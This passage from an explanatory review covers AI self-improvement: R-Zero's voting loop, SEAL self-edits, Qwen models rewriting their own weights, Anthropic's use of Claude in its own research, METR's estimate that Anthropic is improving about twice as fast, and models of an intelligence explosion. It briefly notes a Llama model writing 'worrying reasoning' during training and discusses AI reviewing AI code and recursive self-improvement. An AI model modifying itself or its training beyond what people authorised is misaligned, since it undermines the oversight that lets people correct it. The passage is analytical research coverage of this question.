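Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, gained only 3.2 points, and did slightly better when it trained on problems chosen by people. Part of Qwen's improvement may therefore have come from learning to use skills from pretraining more reliably. Zhao and colleagues also report that the Llama version occasionally wrote worrying reasoning during training, and call for more work on safety.

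### When the model's own answers are the verifier

Few subjects have anything like a Python interpreter to check answers. In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried using a vote instead. (This is a different Huang from the one who studied self-correction.) Zelikman and colleagues had suggested something similar in 2022 for problems with no known answer.

R-Zero makes two copies of a model, a challenger that writes questions and a solver that answers each one several times. The solver then trains on the questions, with its own most common answer treated as correct. If p is the share of answers that agree with the most common one, the challenger's main reward is

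r = 1 − 2|p − 1/2|

This is highest when half the answers agree, so the challenger learns to write questions on which the solver is divided.

A majority vote is least reliable on these questions. Suppose the solver answers a question nine times and all its wrong answers are the same. If each answer has a 90% chance of being right, the majority is right 99.9% of the time. At 60%, that falls to 73%. At 40%, the majority is right only 27% of the time, so voting does worse than a single answer.

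R-Zero still produced gains at first. The Chinese technology site Huxiu (2026) reports in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* that a text-only Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights improved by 6.49 points in mathematics and 7.54 in general reasoning. The *R-Zero* project page reports that the 8-billion-weight version gained 3.81 points in general reasoning after three rounds.

Meanwhile, the share of correct answers in the solver's training data fell from 79% to 63%, according to *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026). Huxiu reports that performance also began to fall after a few rounds. In VisPlay, a similar system for models that read images, the share of correct answers fell from 72% to 61% over three rounds as the question-writer improved.

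Other researchers have tried to make such gains last longer. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) keeps R-Zero's two roles but shows the challenger some human-written questions and adds those of medium difficulty to the solver's training. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), a model labels an existing pool of problems instead of inventing new ones. The share of correct labels rose over three rounds, even as the selected problems got harder. Falling label quality is therefore a weakness of R-Zero's design, not an inevitable result of a model labeling its own data.

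*MM-Zero* (2026) reports the longest run of improvement for a loop of this kind, at five rounds. Its model scored 50.7% on visual mathematics at the start, 54.1% after three rounds and 56.6% after five, with no sign of levelling off. The model accepts images and its tasks used them, so the result is only indirect evidence about text-only models.

### Study notes that become training data

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) introduces SEAL, a method that gives a model more control over how it trains. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", which may restate the passage, draw out its implications or specify training settings such as the learning rate. Software trains a copy of the model on the self-edit, then tests the copy on questions about the passage without showing it the passage. The software rewards the model for self-edits that lead to good scores,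 so the model learns to write better ones.

Huxiu reports that a model with 7 billion weights answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before studying the passages, and 47.0% after training on self-edits it wrote following two rounds of reinforcement learning. Its self-edits worked better as training data than text written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. In a separate test on visual puzzles written out as text, two rounds of reinforcement learning raised a small Llama model's success rate from 20% to 72.5%.

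SEAL comes closer than STaR to improving how a model learns, because its reward trains the model to teach itself. But it takes a lot of computation, since judging each self-edit requires training and testing a copy of the model. Later edits can also cause the catastrophic forgetting that Javed described. Huxiu reports that SEAL's developers recommend keeping most facts in an external memory and changing the weights only for experience that should permanently affect the model's behaviour.

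### Editing the numbers directly

A model can also change its weights without training, by writing a short program that alters many of them at once. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen3.5 models of four sizes. These models also accept images, but the editing sessions used only text.

In each session, a model received its graded answers to maths practice problems. It could use Python to read and change a copy of its weights, and could run itself up to 20 times to examine its internal activity or compare the edited copy with the original. The software blocked ordinary training.

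The version with 27 billion weights noticed that it lost most of its marks by failing to finish. In a session that allowed 4,096 tokens per answer, 80.5% of its answers ran out of room, but 96% of those it finished were correct. It compared its internal activity on 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers, and calculated the direction u in which the averages differed. Then it changed two matrices W in an early layer to

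W′ = W − 0.05 uuᵀW

which weakens whatever the layer writes in that direction by 5%. On 490 new problems, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

As a safeguard in later sessions, software tested each edit on problems the model hadn't seen, and the model then decided whether to submit it. In eight sessions, it submitted three edits and withdrew five times. The edits from the first, second and eighth sessions raised accuracy to 57.8%, 61.3% and 63.8%, although the first of these gains was too small to distinguish from chance. The best edit, which raised accuracy by 6.6 points, added 0.5 to one setting in 48 of the model's layers. As with the first edit, much of the gain came from answers that no longer ran out of tokens. In one case, the original model had repeated a sentence 549 times without giving an answer.

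The gains over these eight sessions were not cumulative, although Fan and colleagues' statement that the model's "accuracy only rises" makes them sound so. Every session started from the original weights, the 6.6 points came from a single edit, and no edited model ever worked on itself. The procedure also did not ensure that scores would rise, since the software compared each edit with the original model and not with the best edit so far. Three edits of different quality will fall into rising order by chance one time in six.

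The smaller models did badly. The one with 2 billion weights never made an edit. The 4-billion version added random noise to its weights, found in every test that it could no longer solve any problems, and kept adding noise before finally withdrawing. The 9-billion version tested its edits only on problems it had already failed, so the tests couldn't show a loss of accuracy. It submitted its edit, and its score on new problems fell from 47.5% to zero.

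Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges as models get larger. That may be right, but they ran few sessions with the smaller models. At the longer token limit, which they used for all four sizes, the largest model also withdrew its edit. Its successful edits came from sessions with shorter answers, which left time for more tests.

A second experiment shows more clearly that the large model could find a fault. The researchers overwrote eight rows of one matrix with noise, after which the damaged copy solved nothing. The undamaged model examined the copy, identified the damaged matrix and capped its extreme values, which raised accuracy to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% before the damage. It had also capped values in 19 healthy matrices, and without those changes the copy would have scored 55.0%.

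Some research covers repeated weight editing, though not by a model on itself. *Language Models Can Manufacture and Scale Looped Transformers via Weight Rewriting* (2026) describes four rounds in which agents edited a separate model with 1.4 billion weights. Agents could start from an earlier round's result and had notes on what earlier agents had found. The edit the researchers kept came from the second round and changed fewer than 60,000 weights.

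### Where the new information comes from

| Method | What the model couldn't supply itself | How long the gains lasted |
|---|---|---|
| STaR | Problems and known answers | 16 rounds in addition, 46 in school maths |
| Absolute Zero | The results of running programs | Beyond 200 training steps in the two larger models |
| R-Zero | Nothing after the original training | About three rounds, followed by a decline |
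| SEAL | New passages and questions with known answers | Two rounds reported |
| Direct editing | Grades on practice problems | One edit, with no attempt to build on it |

R-Zero's early gains are real, but they draw on knowledge the model already had. When the model usually answers a question correctly, a majority vote over its answers can identify the correct one, and training on that answer makes the model give it more consistently. Once the challenger moves on to questions that the solver usually gets wrong, the solver no longer has a reliable majority answer to learn from.

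Python carries out calculations that the model can't yet do reliably, but it doesn't supply facts about the world. The model can keep learning from the results as long as it can write puzzles at the edge of its ability. This is enough to improve its programming and mathematics, but it can't teach the model who won an election held after its training ended. SEAL could teach it that, because the passage it is given would contain the result.

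Direct editing needed very little information because the model's fault was simple and it already knew how to solve many of the problems it was failing. A few hundred graded answers were enough to show that it wasn't stopping, but they would be far too few to teach it a new branch of mathematics.

A source of new information can also stop being useful as the model improves. Liu and van der Schaar (2025) cite evidence in *Position: Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* that these loops weaken when a model's ability to solve problems outgrows its ability to check solutions. They also object that people design the loop and then leave it fixed. In STaR, for example, people chose the problems, the hints and the training method, and none of these changed as the model got better. SEAL lets the model make some of these choices, but people still decide which passages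 it reads and what counts as having learned them.

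## Whether each gain speeds up the next

A loop like SEAL has fixed rules, but an AI company can change any part of its process when progress slows. Its staff can collect new data, buy more chips or try another training method, and its current models now do much of the work. Good expected better machines to design their successors faster, and a company that builds each model with help from the last one is the closest thing yet to a test of that idea. The Claude and GPT models that do this work also accept images, but they write code and run experiments through text.

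### How much of the work Claude does

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before Claude Code came out in February 2025. *When AI builds itself*, the company's June 2026 account of its own automation, also reports that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. That increase overstates the productivity gain, but Thomas Kwa argued in a METR note that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold rise would mean coding agents alone had more than doubled what individual researchers get done.

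Anthropic's staff estimate a larger gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median answer was that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic expects, with good reason, that the true figure is somewhat lower. METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey was weak evidence because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and because people find it hard to make this kind of estimate accurately.

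Anthropic gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI system, and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible without failing the correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The size of the speed-up depends heavily on how slow the original code was, and Anthropic warns that real training runs didn't get 52 times faster. Comparing models on the same code is more useful, and shows a very large improvement in under a year.

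The other experiment gave agents an open research problem: can a weak model supervise the training of a stronger one? The weak model's own performance sets a floor, and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers sets a ceiling. The score is the share of the gap that a method recovers:

(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling in about a week. A team of Claude agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours between them and about $18,000 of computing. If each person worked 40 hours, the agents worked ten times as many hours in total. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, the researchers' result would be about 65% and the agents' more than 79%.

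The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The method also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. Still, these agents did better than the ones in Salvaggio's example, which worked on the questions behind unpublished papers. This may be because these agents had a score to improve.

Anthropic also tried to measure judgement. It found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had made a poor choice, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. This sample favours the models because it includes only poor choices by researchers. On 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the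 copy judging the suggestions preferred the model's only about 20% of the time.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

All this shows that Claude helps with research, but the gains could be lost to time spent waiting for chips, reviewing code or running experiments that lead nowhere. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses the more important question of whether the models themselves are improving faster.

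Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR made this estimate. From August to October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff interviewed some 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Their main public measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. They compared how fast AECI had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

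The recent pace was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the rise since then, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR settled on "around twice" but wouldn't be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

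METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If the 80% figure is right, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help, rather than 1.9 times. METR is much surer that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) wasn't the cause. It also thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025.

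Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic was allowed to remove anything that wasn't public, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other AI developers move faster. This included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR took no payment, but it disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period, and that a colleague had reviewed that person's work.

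The redactions matter more because Anthropic's public statements did not match its private ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August said AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

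METR's figure applies to "well-specified tasks", the sort that software or another model can grade. METR's time horizons had the same limitation, and the models did badly when METR asked them to design useful tests. So Anthropic's models may be improving twice as fast at passing checks without improving that fast at everything its researchers do.

### A late start or a faster lab

The best alternative explanation of METR's result comes from *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous thread of short posts. Progress at the frontier roughly doubled in pace in the second half of 2024, when OpenAI started to train reasoning models with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Nobody attributed that change to coding agents, which weren't yet good enough. Anthropic's models sped up by about the same factor, but not until late 2025. On this reading, Anthropic got the same one-off benefit from reasoning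 training a year later, which would explain its speedup without AI that builds AI. If both explanations were right and their effects combined, the frontier should have sped up a second time, to about four times its original pace, but it hasn't.

This fits METR's lower figure for all developers, and METR thinks AI wasn't the only reason for the fast pace in late 2025. It is less clear that a one-off change in training would keep the pace high a year later. METR believes AI is the main reason the pace is still high, but Anthropic redacted the reasons for that belief, so there is little public evidence against the rival explanation.

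The shape of the curve is also somewhat uncertain. Another forum user, dprkay (2026), replotted METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a sudden jump with the first Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fits the data well. Mythos belonged to a new and larger family of models, so some of the gain may have come from size. A jump with no change in slope doesn't fit, mainly because of the unreleased models that Anthropic let METR include. The public models alone are compatible with such a jump, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

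### OpenAI's loss curve

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on unseen code from the company's codebase. This loss measures only how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast.

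The loss is the logarithm of a quantity called perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity used to fall by about 2% a year and now falls by about 14%:

1 − e^(−0.022) ≈ 0.02

1 − e^(−0.156) ≈ 0.14

The sevenfold change doesn't mean that AI has made OpenAI's research seven times faster. According to gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years before the change, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model released around the turning point as two years of research coming together at once. A company that fixes such a problem gets several delayed gains in quick succession, including the benefit of chips it bought during the delay. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but treats it as the default explanation. That seems right, because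 a slow period followed by a fast one looks like acceleration even if AI contributed nothing.

Loss also omits much of what makes current models useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in reply and noted that the measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

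OpenAI's loss has broken sharply from the old trend, while two indexes built from benchmark scores show no such break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers. If a company's base model gets better at prediction but gains less from extra reasoning, its benchmark scores may not rise as fast as its loss falls. For now, neither loss nor benchmark scores alone are a safe guide to the pace of research.

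### The research intern and a text-only comparison

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal Sam Altman had set a year earlier. The company defines this as a system that carries out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days (Ammon News, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, 2026). OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

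That definition leaves the choice of task to people, so such an intern could greatly speed up research without being able to direct it. The division of labour is much the same as in Anthropic's experiment on weak supervisors, where people set the problem and the agents designed the experiments.

OpenAI used three tests to look for signs of self-improvement in gpt-oss-120b, which accepts only text. The first was SWE-bench Verified. In the second, the model had to reproduce code changes that OpenAI employees had made, and hidden tests graded the results. In the third, it had to replicate ten papers from a leading machine learning conference from scratch, including writing the code and running the experiments. On the employees' code changes, the gpt-oss models scored only two percentage points below o4-mini, which accepts images. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were still the best models on all three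 tests.

These results date from August 2025, so they are weak evidence about the best text-only models now. They suggest that a model can do this kind of engineering almost as well without image input. But all three tests measure whether a model can repeat work that people have already done. A high score would show that the model could help build its successor, but it would not show that the successor would arrive any sooner.

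### When gains feed on themselves

A company could double its pace once by adopting a better tool, then keep that pace or gradually slow down. Good's intelligence explosion requires the pace to keep rising.

Suppose that AI capability doubles, by whatever measure. Research then goes s times as fast, because the better models are more helpful. But researchers tend to use up the easy ideas first, so the next doubling takes d times as much research. If one doubling takes time Tₙ, the next takes

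Tₙ₊₁ = Tₙ × d / s

Progress accelerates only if s is greater than d, which means that better models must speed up research by more than new ideas become harder to find. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and each one needs twice as much research as the one before (d = 2):

| Research speeds up by (s) | Months for the first four doublings | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 12, 16, 21, 28 | Progress slows, although AI helps more each time |
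| 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Progress continues at a steady pace |
| 3 times | 12, 8, 5.3, 3.6 | Progress accelerates |

In the top row, AI makes researchers 50% faster with every doubling, yet progress still slows down. So evidence that AI helps researchers, even that it helps them more each year, is not enough to show that an explosion has begun. In the bottom row, the doubling times shrink so quickly that the formula gives an unlimited number of doublings within 36 months, so in reality s would eventually have to fall or d would have to rise.

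The formula leaves out everything a company adds from outside. Hiring more staff and buying more chips during each doubling can make up for the harder ideas, which is roughly how AI companies kept up a steady pace before their models were much help. A company that suddenly bought far more chips could also accelerate without any feedback. METR's confidence that training compute hadn't grown faster matters because it removes the most obvious explanation of this kind.

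METR's estimate compares two straight lines, so it shows that the pace changed but not that it is still rising. That looks like the middle row after a one-off improvement, but Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who didn't work on the assessment, makes a good argument that it would mean more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she points out that a company moving twice as fast also uses up its easy ideas twice as fast. Anthropic's human workforce is growing at about the old rate, so the help from AI has to keep increasing just to hold the new pace. If the doubled pace lasts and AI is sustaining it, s must be keeping up with d. Progress would accelerate again only if s exceeded d.

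AIDE² is the only system described so far whose developers tested something close to s directly, and its improved agent was no better at editing than the human-built one. But AIDE² could change only a scaffold. An AI company can also change the weights, the training data and the chips, which gives it many more ways to find the next gain.

### Why researchers would have to be ten times faster

Doubling overall progress requires much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra works backwards from METR's figure to estimate how much more.

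Capability depends on training compute and on how efficiently the company's methods use it. If compute grows at its old rate, better methods have to supply all the extra progress. Let c be the share of earlier progress that came from more compute. To double the total, the methods have to improve faster by a factor of

(2 − c) / (1 − c)

which is 2.5 if compute had supplied a third of the progress, and 3 if it had supplied half. Cotra's own estimate is 2.5 to 3, widened to between 2 and 3 because METR's figures are uncertain.

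Finding better methods takes both research labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that

speed of research = √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same chips, making research two to three times faster then takes four to nine times as much labour. Because ideas have also been getting harder to find, she puts the figure at about ten times. She means that AI would have to let every researcher think, read and type ten times as fast, which would help much more than hiring nine colleagues for each of them.

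Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her own figure. The agreement is weaker than it looks, because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them, and Cotra's figure is sensitive to the assumed contributions of labour and compute, which nobody has measured for AI research. If labour counted for a third of the result and compute for two thirds, making research two to three times faster would take 8 to 27 times as much labour, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. If AI had nothing to do with Anthropic's acceleration, as nostalgebraist's explanation suggests, there would be no AI speed-up for the calculation to explain.

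### Chips and judgement

The same square root shows how a shortage of chips could stop the feedback. In the accelerating row of the table, each doubling triples the speed of research. If it instead tripled the amount of research labour while the number of chips stayed fixed, research would speed up by only √3, or about 1.7 times, but the next doubling would still take twice as much research. Successive doublings would then take 12, 14 and 16 months. Progress would slow because the added researchers would be waiting for chips to run their experiments.

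The most important unknown here is probably how far extra labour can make up for missing compute. Better researchers can choose more informative experiments, run them on smaller models or make the code faster, as Claude did in Anthropic's speed test. But some questions about large models may be unanswerable until somebody trains one. If labour couldn't replace compute at all, no amount of extra labour would help without more chips.

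*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press report (Chan and Huamani, 2026), says METR found that neither computing power nor data was holding Anthropic back. This finding is the strongest public reason to doubt that chips will soon stop the acceleration. However, the analysis behind it is redacted, and a bottleneck that is absent at twice the old pace could still appear at five times. Anthropic says limits on chip production, electricity or the speed of connections between chips could halt the trend, though it thinks this unlikely.

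People are the other possible bottleneck. Anthropic's engineers already can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it, so the company has another copy of Claude review every proposed change. In a retrospective test, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the company's chat service.

Choosing what to work on is harder to hand over to AI. METR reports that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers described signs that this could change soon. Salvaggio expects people's choice of tasks to slow the process. Anthropic replies that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that setting the direction is less than 10% of the work.

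Amdahl's law, which Gwern applied to human approval, shows how much speedup that would still allow. If people do 5% of the work at their old speed and everything else becomes instantaneous, the whole process can run up to 20 times as fast. Human judgement would then limit the speedup, but at a level far above anything METR has measured. However, this argument assumes that the amount of work needed to provide direction stays fixed. Someone who can launch 20 times as many experiments has 20 times as many results to interpret and far more ways to waste expensive chips. Anthropic's staff already have many more ideas and new projects than the company can pursue.

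### Within a year, or much later

Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" of METR's result leads to superintelligence within a year. Faster researchers would produce better models, which would make the researchers faster still. She doesn't present this as a firm prediction, but she considers METR's report the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. Her scenario is the case where Anthropic is already in the bottom row of the table.

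Ege Erdil, another AI researcher, doubts that automating AI research would set off such a fast explosion and expects it to take much longer. In February 2026, before METR's work at Anthropic, Kwa published a simple eight-parameter model in METR's notes. It predicted 99% automation of AI research in about 2032.

Cotra and Erdil disagree about how likely AI is to speed up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and to keep doing so when chips and human attention run short. Cotra's extrapolation describes only what would follow if the gains compound, so it doesn't directly contradict Erdil's view.

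If METR is right about Anthropic, forecasters have recently expected progress to be slower than it was. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who later helped Cotra with her modelling, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. That is a reason to take forecasts of short timelines more seriously than most people did a year ago. But forecasters who didn't expect the pace to double may still be right to doubt that it will double again.
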